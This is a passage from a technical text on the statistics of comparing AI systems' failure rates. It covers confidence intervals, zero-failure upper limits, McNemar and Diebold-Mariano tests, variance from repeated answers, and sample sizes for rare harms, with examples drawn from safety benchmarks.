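The last three methods give similar answers, and all are much better than the first. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, both of which had close to the nominal coverage at every size.

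Comparisons of two systems had the same problem: when each system had its own independent results, the normal interval for the difference covered the true difference far less often than its nominal level in small sets. Replacing 1.96 with the larger values from Student's t-distribution improved coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful. A Bayesian analysis, which draws many pairs of rates from the two updated distributions and subtracts one from the other, worked well. The same draws give the probability that one system is better. In the background section's example, where A failed 15 of 120 scenarios and B failed 9, the probability that B has the lower failure rate is about 90%, assuming uniform priors and ignoring the pairing.

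For paired comparisons, the simulation gave both systems random accuracies and a correlation that was usually positive, since questions that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. The Bayesian method drew 10,000 combinations of the two accuracies and the correlation from the prior, and weighted each by how well it explained the four counts: both right, only A right, only B right and both wrong. In small sets, coverage was much too low for all the non-Bayesian methods. In further simulations with fixed accuracies, the paired normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the systems were equally accurate, but did worse as the gap between them grew. The choice of method therefore seems to matter less for detecting a difference than for estimating its size.

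### How much depends on the prior

The main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed as its prior. This guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues answer this objection with more simulations. They kept the uniform prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and also tried fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. The wrong prior tended to make the intervals too wide in small sets, but this error shrank quickly with more cases. Coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. They advise against more informative priors, which can narrow the intervals but are often arbitrary or hard to justify.

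This is a good answer for ordinary accuracy scores, but none of these simulations covers failure rates of 1% or less. A uniform prior is implausible for rare harms because it gives a 99% probability to failure rates above 1%. After 50 cases with no failures, the Bayesian interval in the table starts at 0.05%. If the true rate is 0.01%, almost every evaluation of this size will find no failures, so almost every interval will exclude the true rate. This error is on the cautious side, and evaluators can avoid it by reporting only an upper limit.

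An optimistic prior is more dangerous. Suppose a developer chooses a Beta prior with parameters 1 and 99, which has an average failure rate of 1%. After 50 clean cases, the 95% upper limit is 2.0%, compared with 5.7% under the uniform prior. Choosing this prior over the uniform one has the same effect as adding 98 clean cases that were never run. Anyone who uses such a prior should also report the result with a uniform one.

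### What no failures can show

Medical researchers often face the same situation in small pilot studies, where no patient suffers the side effect they are worried about. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper limit for this case. If the true failure rate is $r$, each independent case passes with probability $1-r$, and all $n$ cases pass with probability $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

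$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This gives 5.8% for 50 cases and 1.0% for 300. A handy approximation is $3/n$, the "rule of three". (The limit for 50 cases is lower than the 7.1% in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

The formula can also be used to choose a sample size. Carter and Woolson apply it to a pilot study of a treatment to protect patients from the irreversible hearing loss that a cancer drug causes in up to 31% of them. If seven patients all keep their hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. Safety evaluations usually need much lower limits. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% level, but ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, produces a harmful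 response, the upper limit is 0.57%.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how common the harm might be. In Kaur's example from the background section, the harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, and 520 prompts without a failure barely distinguish them. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would be about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. Even one failure in 520 prompts would be about seven times as likely under the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate.

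If two systems both pass the same 300 cases, the upper limit also applies to the difference between their failure rates. With 95% confidence, the share of cases on which at least one of them fails is below 1%, so their failure rates can't differ by more than 1 percentage point. That would be enough to claim non-inferiority with a 1-point margin. However, it doesn't show which system is safer, and a possible difference of 1 point may be enormous if the harm is catastrophic.

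Evaluators can learn more by using harder tests. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is safe. It would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign's success rates are illustrative, and real evaluators would have to estimate them, for example by running the campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. They would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because an attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answers.

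*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to make rare failures common enough to count. It covers a base model and a fine-tuned version, both of which typically show no failures in 2,000 runs. Measuring the two failure rates directly takes a few hundred thousand runs. The method shifts the model's output scores in the direction opposite to the change from fine-tuning, counts the failures that appear, and extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate back along a straight line. This requires access to the model's internal scores, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the extrapolation.

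### The exact McNemar test

When two systems do fail on some of the same cases, the evidence about which is safer comes from the discordant cases. If the systems are equally safe, a discordant case is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* calculates how surprising the observed split would be. With $d$ discordant cases, of which $s$ favour the system with fewer wins, the two-sided p-value is

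$$p=2\sum_{x=0}^{s}\binom{d}{x}\frac{1}{2^d},$$

or 1 if the split is even. If all five of five discordant cases favour B, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. If all six of six do, it is 2/64, or 0.031. An evaluation with fewer than six discordant cases therefore can't reach the 0.05 threshold, even if it has thousands of cases in total. With more discordant cases, the test tolerates some that go the other way: one of 9, two of 12, five of 20 or seventeen of 50.

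This limit affects real evaluations. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) made 48 comparisons of how well people and an audio language model noticed faults in recordings, each using at most eight clips. Only two comparisons reached significance at the 0.05 level, and in both, people flagged all eight clips and the model flagged none. In some others, people and the model disagreed on five clips, all in the same direction, but five were too few to reach that level.

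For the example of 120 scenarios, the exact test gives noticeably larger p-values than the normal approximation in the background section:

| Only A fails | Only B fails | Normal approximation | Exact test | Mid-p test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.11 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The exact test never declares false differences more often than the threshold allows, but it is usually too strict. For example, with eight discordant cases, an 8–0 split has a p-value of 0.008 and a 7–1 split has a p-value of 0.07. Only the first is significant at the 5% threshold, so the test's actual rate of false differences, called its size, is 0.8%. The *mid-p* version reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated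 the size of both versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's size averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's size averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although this isn't guaranteed in general. The size of the ordinary McNemar test, which uses a normal approximation, exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

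Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact test or the normal version with a "continuity correction", which approximates the exact test. The evaluation library in Chandrahas (2026), *evalci*, instead uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and the continuity correction otherwise. The exact test may still be reasonable for safety claims because it keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, as long as its users know that it misses more real differences. Evaluators should choose the version before seeing the results, since five discordant cases that all favor one system are significant at the 5% level under the mid-p test (p = 0.031) but not under the exact test.

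The normal and exact versions usually agree in large sets, but not always. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Their scores differ by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 under the normal version and 0.054 under the exact one. The two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and a conclusion that depends on which version is used is weak in either case.

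The test also does not measure the size of the difference. A 6–0 split gives the same p-value in 60 cases as in 6,000, though the failure rates differ by 10 percentage points in the first set and 0.1 in the second. The split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of discordant cases that favour B runs from 54% to 100%.

### Noise from cases and noise from answers

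So far each system has answered each case once. Because answers vary between attempts, a discordant case may only reflect luck. The law of total variance separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of cases. If $D$ is the loss differential and $x$ is the case, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[D\mid x]\big)}_{\text{choice of cases}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[D\mid x]\big)}_{\text{repeated answers}}.$$

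The first term measures how much the systems' average difference varies from case to case. The second measures how much the difference on a single case varies from one attempt to the next. If each system answers each of $n$ cases $K$ times, the variance of the average differential is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{cases}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right).$$

Suppose $V_{\text{cases}}=0.03$ and $V_{\text{answers}}=0.07$, with 120 cases. One answer per case gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Five answers per case reduce it to 1.9, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to 1.6.

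Wang estimated both terms for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. Two simple methods give poor estimates. The first runs the whole evaluation a few times and measures how much the total score varies. This ignores the choice of cases and discards information about the answers. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the resulting estimate was about 500 times as variable as one based on the individual questions. The second method averages a few answers per question and treats the remaining variation as noise from the cases. Some of that variation is still noise from the answers and must be subtracted. Without this correction, estimates from five answers per question on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 had errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

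Wang's full figures for HumanEval, the programming benchmark from the background section, also show what averaging achieves without pairing:

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone helps only moderately, because each leaves one large source of noise in place.

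In a second example, developers trained two versions of a model, A and B, from the same checkpoint and tested both at regular intervals on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. B scored higher throughout, but every test used the same 500 tasks, so the scores alone couldn't show whether B would also do better on others. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). When Wang also averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, it rose to 3.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0005). Each checkpoint is technically a different system, so this last result compares two stretches of training, not two finished models.

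Averaging helped so much in this example because the standard error from answers was about six times as large as the standard error from tasks. Wang also found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score.

There is less evidence about safety. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each harmful prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. A single response agreed with the majority of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three responses did so on 95%. The study recommends at least three responses per prompt. But the majority is a poor standard for safety, because a prompt that produces a harmful response in 4 of 20 attempts would count as safe. The average failure rate includes those four failures.

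### What repeated answers cannot fix

Repeating a test gives no information about cases that are not in the evaluation. Suppose a system fails every time on 5% of all cases. A set of 50 cases will contain none of them about 8% of the time, and the system will then look perfectly safe however often the evaluators repeat the test. A thousand responses without a failure therefore do not support a 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate if they come from only 50 prompts, though they would if each came from a different prompt.

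For the same reason, new cases are better than repeated answers if both take the same effort to collect. With a fixed total of $T=nK$ answers per system, the variance is $V_{\text{cases}}/n+V_{\text{answers}}/T$. The second term stays the same however the evaluators divide the total, and the first is smallest with one answer per case. Repetition makes sense when a new case takes much more effort than another answer, as with scenarios that a physician has to write.

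Reported failure rates can also be unclear when a model answers each prompt several times. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to someone who asks once.

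Finally, the average over many answers may be the wrong thing to compare. Wang imagines a model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never the rest. The second has the higher average, but if a program can check the answers, the first will eventually solve every problem with repeated attempts, while the second will stay at 50%. Repeated attempts matter for safety too, because the persistent attacker from the previous section needs only one success. Evaluators can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature instead of averaging many answers, but this usually changes the failure rate too, so they would be testing a different system from the one people use.

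### How many cases a rare harm needs

Suppose A fails on 2% of cases and B on 1%, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 0.05 threshold. Kotawala gives the standard formula for the number of paired cases:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{(r_A-r_B)^2}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the failure rates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss differential, which equals the share of discordant cases minus $(r_A-r_B)^2$. If the systems fail independently of each other, the share of discordant cases is 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.98, or 2.96%. The variance is then 0.0295, and

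$$n=\frac{7.85\times0.0295}{0.01^2}\approx 2{,}320.$$

About 69 of these cases would be discordant, of which 46 would favour B and 23 would favour A. At the other extreme, B fails only where A fails too. The share of discordant cases is then 1%, all of them favour B, and the formula gives about 780 cases. The exact McNemar test needs about 790, since that is how many it takes for an 80% chance of at least six discordant cases. The rarer the failures, the larger the numbers:

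| Failure rates of A and B | B fails only where A does | Half of B's failures shared with A | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 70 | 150 | 200 |
| 2% and 1% | 780 | 1,560 | 2,320 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 7,840 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 78,500 | 157,000 | 235,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rates requires about ten times as many cases. Evaluators rarely know the overlap in advance, so they should assume little overlap or estimate it from a pilot study. Wang's rule of thumb gives about 1,160 cases for rates of 2% and 1%, but it may not hold for rare failures.

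Power calculators can lead to sample sizes that are too small for paired comparisons. Many handle only unpaired comparisons, so users may multiply the number of cases given for each system by one minus the correlation between the systems. Kotawala tried this for accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. Three of the five formulas and programs examined gave about 515 cases, half of the correct 1,028. Each program is correct for the calculation it was designed to do, but the adjustment leaves out the noise of the second system.

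Most evaluations in use are much smaller than the table shows they need to be. With 120 cases, failure rates of 2% and 1%, and independent failures, there are usually only three or four discordant cases, and the exact test has about 1% power. Kaur calculated the power of eight published evaluation suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, treating the two systems' results as independent. Half of the suites reached 80% power when the higher rate was 8%, but none did when it was 1%. At that rate, AdvBench had 23% power and HarmBench, a similar set of 400 prompts, had 19%.

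## Losses that are correlated over time

The tests in the previous section assume that the result on one case gives no information about the result on the next. This assumption fails when a mistake carries over from one case to another, or when a single event affects several cases in a row. The loss differentials then have *serial dependence*, meaning that those close together in time are correlated. If the correlation is positive, 120 cases contain less information than 120 independent ones, and the usual standard error is too small. Diebold and Mariano's test, designed for forecasts, accounts for this correlation.

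### Where serial dependence arises

Serial dependence can arise within a single interaction. If an assistant accepts a false claim in the third turn of a conversation, it will probably build on that claim in the fourth. An agent that misreads its instructions early in a run may repeat the error at every later step, and if it keeps notes between tasks, the error can spread to the next task.

In logs of deployed use, similar requests can arrive close together in time. After someone publishes a successful jailbreak, other users may copy it for days, and a system that fails on the first copy will probably fail on most of the others.

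Forecast errors are correlated when the forecasts' horizons overlap. Suppose an AI system forecasts inflation every quarter, five quarters ahead. Each error comes from surprises in the five quarters between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasts made one quarter apart share four of those quarters, so an oil shock can make both inaccurate. Forecasts made five or more quarters apart share none. In general, if forecasts made $h$ periods ahead are the best possible under squared-error loss, their errors are correlated only when the forecasts are at most $h-1$ periods apart.

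For a paired comparison, only dependence in the loss differential matters. For example, a wave of attacks that succeeds only against system A produces a run of positive differentials.

Turns in a conversation and steps in an agent run are hard to pair across systems, because each system's answers change what happens next. By the fourth turn of a conversation, the two systems may be answering quite different questions, so it is usually better to score the whole conversation or agent run as one case. If evaluators do score turns separately and have many separate conversations, each conversation forms a cluster, which the next section covers. The methods in this section are for one long sequence of cases, such as a month of live requests that both systems process, with only system A's answers shown to users.

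Serial dependence does not arise when evaluators draw cases independently and start each run afresh. The order of the cases is then arbitrary, and ordinary paired tests are appropriate. Software may still correct for serial dependence. With 120 cases, for example, the Diebold-Mariano function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, corrects by default for correlation between cases up to five places apart. Shuffling the rows would change the p-value, even though the evidence would be the same. Users can avoid this by setting the number of lags to zero.

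### The Diebold-Mariano statistic step by step

Let $d_1,\dots,d_T$ be the loss differentials on $T$ cases in time order, and let $\bar d$ be their average. The *autocovariance* at lag $j$ measures how strongly differentials $j$ places apart move together:

$$\hat\gamma_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

At lag zero, the autocovariance is the ordinary variance. At a higher lag $j$, it is positive if differentials $j$ places apart tend to lie on the same side of the average.

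The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of terms, counted twice. For three cases it is $3\gamma_0+4\gamma_1+2\gamma_2$, since two pairs are one place apart and one pair is two places apart. In a long sequence, almost every case has a neighbour at each short distance, so the variance of the average is approximately $\omega^2/T$, where

$$\omega^2=\gamma_0+2(\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\gamma_3+\cdots)$$

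is the *long-run variance*. The Diebold-Mariano statistic divides the average differential by the resulting standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}.$$

In large samples, the statistic is significant at the 0.05 level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If all the autocovariances are zero, it is the same as the statistic in the ordinary paired test.

Suppose two systems, A and B, process the same 120 requests in order, and graders score the severity of each failure. The loss differential averages 0.12, in B's favour, and has a variance of 0.25. Ignoring the order gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/120}$, or 0.046, and a t-value of 2.6 (p ≈ 0.009).

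Now suppose neighbouring differentials have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on). These correlations add up to 1, so the long-run variance is $0.25\times(1+2\times1)$, or 0.75. This is three times the variance without correlation, so the 120 cases give only as much precision as 40 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.079 and the t-value falls to 1.5 (p ≈ 0.13). The 95% interval for the difference widens from (0.03, 0.21) to (−0.03, 0.27).

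If the correlation at lag $j$ is $\rho^j$, as in this example, dependence multiplies the variance of the average by about $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$:

| Correlation of neighbouring differentials | Variance multiplied by | Effective number of cases, out of 120 | False differences if the analyst ignores the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 180 | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 80 | 11% |
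| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 13 | 51% |

Negative correlation makes the average more precise. It could arise if an agent with memory became more careful after each failure.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The example assumes that the analyst knows the correlations. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from the same small sample. Adding up the sample autocovariances at every lag always gives an estimate of exactly zero, because the deviations from the sample average sum to zero. The analyst therefore has to stop at some lag or give distant lags less weight.

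The original test gives full weight to every lag up to $h-1$ and none to later lags. This rule comes from the theory of overlapping forecasts. A log of user requests has no horizon, so the rule cannot determine where to stop. *Bartlett weights*, which fall linearly from 1 at lag zero to 0 at a cutoff $M$, can be used without a horizon, and the resulting estimate is never negative.

In small samples, the estimated long-run variance also tends to be too low. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe a widely used correction, which Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997. It multiplies the Diebold-Mariano statistic by

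$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For 40 cases and a horizon of 5, the factor is 0.89 and the 5% critical value is 2.02. The uncorrected statistic therefore has to reach 2.28 for significance. With 120 cases at the same horizon, it has to reach only 2.06.

The correction helps little when there is no horizon. By default, statsmodels sets $h$ to 1, so the correction factor for 120 cases is 0.996 however strongly the losses are correlated.

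### When the estimated variance is negative

An estimate of the long-run variance can be negative if it gives full weight to a few lags. For example, eight loss differentials that alternate between 1 and 0 have an ordinary variance of 0.25 and an autocovariance of −0.22 at lag 1. At a horizon of 2, the estimated long-run variance is 0.25 − 2 × 0.22, or about −0.19. The Diebold-Mariano statistic can't be computed in this case because it uses the square root of that estimate.

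Harvey and colleagues simulated how often the estimate is negative. They generated normally distributed errors for two forecasts, with horizons of 2 to 6 and between 8 and 64 cases, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. With a horizon of 6 and no actual correlation, the estimate was negative in 42% of samples of 8 cases, 22% of samples of 16 and 8.5% of samples of 32. Strong correlation made negative estimates less common, but they still occurred in 12% of samples of 16. Negative estimates have also appeared in published work, including two studies of real forecasts with samples of 18 and 24.

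Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the difference automatically significant. Harvey and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives. The table shows how often each rule found a significant difference between equally accurate forecasts, at a horizon of 6 and with strongly correlated errors. The tests used a 10% threshold, so the ideal rate is 10%.

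| Method | 16 cases | 32 cases | 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| If negative, declare a difference | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| If negative, declare no difference | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| If negative, use the ordinary variance | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| If negative, use Bartlett weights | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Always use Bartlett weights | 31% | 24% | 19% |
| Fixed-smoothing test | 12% | 11% | 10% |

The fixed-smoothing test, explained below, was the most reliable. Bartlett weights prevent negative estimates, but on their own they gave the most false positives. At this horizon and with 64 cases, the default settings in statsmodels produce nearly the same test as the fifth row, but with slightly more lenient critical values.

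Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 correction for forecasts one period ahead, where the variance estimate cannot be negative. With 32 cases, the correction had 68% power, against 59% for the fixed-smoothing test. For longer horizons, they recommend the fixed-smoothing test. A simpler option is to use the 1997 correction and declare no difference whenever the estimate is negative, although the table shows this still gives too many false positives.

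### Critical values for a noisy variance

The usual threshold of 1.96 is correct if the long-run variance is known. With 40 correlated cases, the estimate of that variance is so noisy that the test statistic exceeds 1.96 too often by chance. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) use higher critical values that allow for this noise rather than trying to remove it.

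One version keeps the Bartlett weights. Its critical value depends on $b=M/T$, the cutoff as a share of the sample, and is approximately

$$1.96+2.97b+0.42b^2-0.53b^3$$

for a two-sided 5% test. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting $M$ to the square root of $T$, rounded down. For 120 cases, $M$ is 10.

The other version, which is the one in the table above, measures slow waves in the loss differential. Positive serial dependence produces long stretches in which one system does better than usual, followed by long stretches in which it does worse. These stretches resemble waves that complete only a few cycles over the whole evaluation. The method measures the strength of the waves with 1, 2, …, $m$ cycles and averages them:

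$$\hat\omega^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac1T\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T d_t\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{T}\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T d_t\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{T}\Big)^2\right].$$

The estimate is never negative because it is a sum of squares. Each wave contributes two squares, so the statistic approximately follows a t-distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The recommended $m$ is the cube root of $T$, rounded down.

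| Cases | Usual 5% critical value | Bartlett version | Wave version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
| 120 | 1.96 | 2.21 | 2.31 |

A smaller $m$ or a larger $M$ gives better protection against false positives but reduces power.

Coroneo and Iacone tested both versions in a simulation with two equally accurate forecasting methods. One method estimated its model from the most recent 50 or 150 observations, and the other always predicted zero. The evaluations had 40 or 120 cases, and the correlation between successive random errors in the outcome ranged from 0 to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, a test that ignored the dependence found a false difference in 13% of evaluations with 120 cases, instead of the intended 5%, and in a higher percentage of those with 40. Bartlett weights with the usual critical value only partly corrected this. Both fixed-smoothing versions stayed close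 to 5% throughout, as did a bootstrap that resamples blocks of neighbouring cases instead of single cases. With 120 cases, the higher critical values reduced power very little.

These results are for continuous losses, and rare failures are harder to analyze. The earlier example had 120 scenarios, including six that only A failed and none that only B failed. If those six are consecutive requests that copy the same jailbreak, Bartlett weights with $M=10$ reduce the statistic from 2.5 to about 1.2. The exact McNemar test still gives a p-value of 0.031, because it assumes that the six failures are independent. Even the corrected statistic is only a rough guide, since the evaluation contains essentially one event.

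### An application to professional forecasters

Coroneo and Iacone also applied the tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economists. They compared the survey's median forecasts with a naive rule that predicts no change. The data covered output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016. Over the whole period, the survey's forecasts were clearly better than the naive rule's at short horizons. For output growth in the current quarter, the test statistic was above 4 with every method.

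The choice of method mattered more when the data were divided into three periods of 40 quarters. For unemployment in the current quarter between 2007 and 2016, the original test gave a statistic of 2.83, which would be strong evidence that the survey was better if the loss differential had no serial dependence. The test assumes this for current-quarter forecasts, but the correlation between neighbouring quarters was 0.67. Allowing for it reduced the statistic to 1.81 with Bartlett weights and 1.57 with the wave method, neither of which was significant at the 10% threshold.

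A second application used the European Central Bank's survey, with only 44 quarters of data. The usual tests favoured the survey over the naive rule for GDP growth one and two years ahead and for inflation two years ahead. With fixed-smoothing critical values, only the result for GDP growth two years ahead remained significant, at the 10% threshold and with only one of the two versions.

Coroneo and Iacone conclude that some of the surveys' apparent advantage was spurious, although a test on 40 quarters of correlated losses has little power to detect a real advantage.

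### When dependence is too strong

These corrections all assume that the correlation fades reasonably quickly relative to the length of the evaluation. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) examines what happens when it does not. It simulates an outcome that depends on a slowly changing variable. One forecast follows this variable but gets the average level of the outcome wrong, while the other gets the average right but ignores the variable. The variable's *persistence* is its correlation from one period to the next.

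The table shows how often the wave version of the fixed-smoothing test found a significant difference at the 5% threshold, with 100 cases and the recommended setting. The true difference in average loss is the same in every row of the last column.

| Persistence | Forecasts equally accurate | One forecast better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 9% |
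| 0.99 | 60% | 59% |

As persistence increases, power falls before the false-positive rate changes much. A persistence of 0.75 leaves the false-positive rate almost correct but reduces power from 98% to 18%. Part of this drop in power is unavoidable, because the losses become much noisier while the difference between the forecasts stays the same. At a persistence of 0.9, significant results are more common when there is no difference than when there is one. At 0.99, the test gives a significant result about 60% of the time in both situations, so a significant result is almost no evidence of a difference.

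The test fails because a very persistent series may spend the whole evaluation on one side of its true average. The sample average is then far from the true average, but the deviations from the sample average give little sign of this error. Changing the settings does not solve the problem. Using only the slowest wave reduces the false-positive rate at a persistence of 0.99 from 60% to 32%, which is still far too high, and reduces power at a persistence of 0.5 from 76% to 35%.

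When dependence is strong, even a very large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple statistical model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the central bank's target, over 44 quarters. One quarter ahead, the model's mean squared error was 0.14 and the constant forecast's was 1.42. Inflation stayed below 2% for long periods, so the constant forecast made similar errors quarter after quarter, and the correlation between loss differentials in neighbouring quarters was 0.86. With a setting of two waves, which gives some protection against strong dependence, the test statistic was 2.14, below the 5% critical value of 2.78, so the difference was not significant. A setting of twelve waves gave a statistic of 4.15, well above its critical value, but such settings produce many false positives when dependence is strong.

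The model's losses one quarter ahead were almost uncorrelated, so nearly all the dependence came from the constant forecast. It can therefore be harder to show that a good system beats a poor one than that it beats a close competitor. The same could happen when comparing a regularly updated AI system with an old, unmaintained filter. Once attackers find a weakness in the filter, it may fail on every similar request for weeks.

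Before running the test, analysts can check for this problem by plotting the loss differential and its correlations over time. Coroneo and Iacone also suggest a *unit root test*, which checks whether a series is so persistent that it has no stable average to return to. In the inflation example, the unit root test could not rule this out for the loss differential of the one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Such tests have low power in small samples, so this result is a warning but does not prove strong dependence.

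If a single wave of attacks dominates a week, more requests from that week add little evidence. A longer period with several separate waves gives much better evidence. Coroneo and Iacone also mention newer sequential tests that need no assumption about dependence but require losses with a known upper limit. This requirement may be a serious restriction for economic forecasts, but losses of 0 or 1 always meet it. The section on repeated testing covers these tests further.

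### When the average difference shifts

A loss differential can appear serially dependent because its mean changes during the evaluation. Suppose the first 60 of 120 cases are ordinary requests and the last 60 are attacks. System A is better on ordinary requests by 0.1 on average, and System B is better on attacks by 0.3, so B is better by 0.1 overall. Within each half, the differentials are independent with a variance of 0.25.

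Most differentials in the first half are below the overall average, and most in the second half are above it. Neighbouring cases usually come from the same half, so they appear to be correlated. The estimated correlation is about 0.13 at lag 1 and about 0.11 at lag 9. These correlations are small, but they fade very slowly and so add up over many lags. With Bartlett weights and $M=10$, the estimated long-run variance is about 0.62 instead of 0.25. The typical Diebold-Mariano statistic is then 1.4, compared with 2.2 if the analyst measures each half from its own average.

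Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) proved in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that this error does not disappear in larger samples. A changing mean inflates the estimated variance, and the inflation grows with the number of lags. In one of their simulations, the mean differential moved smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5, so the two forecasts were equally accurate on average over the whole period. The noise was independent, with a standard deviation of 1. With 75 cases, the Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy in only 0.2% of samples instead of the intended 5%. With 300 cases, it almost never did. A test this strict will also miss real differences.

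One proposed correction is to subtract a local average, calculated mainly from nearby cases, from each differential before estimating the long-run variance. In the same simulation with 75 cases, the modified test had a false-positive rate of 4.7%. However, subtracting a local average can also remove real serial dependence, which makes the estimated variance too small. With strongly correlated noise, 75 cases and no shift in the mean, the modified test had a false-positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 6.7% for the standard test.

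Whether the shift should count as noise depends on what the evaluators want to claim. The modified test concerns the average difference over the period they observed. If they want to predict next year's average and do not know how many attacks there will be, the changing mix of requests adds uncertainty, and an interval that leaves it out will be too narrow.

When evaluators know the context of each case, they can subtract each context's average, as in the example with two halves, instead of estimating a moving average. They can then check whether any serial dependence remains. If they control the order of the cases, they can also mix the contexts at random, so that a difference between ordinary requests and attacks is not mistaken for a change over time.

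## Cases that share a source

Shuffling the cases removes dependence caused by their order, but not dependence caused by how people wrote them. Suppose evaluators write 10 templates for harmful requests and make 10 variants of each by changing names and details. A system that refuses one variant of a template will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add little information. The 100 cases form 10 *clusters*, or groups of cases that share a source. Questions about one document, translations of one question and bugs in one software repository also form clusters.

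### The design effect

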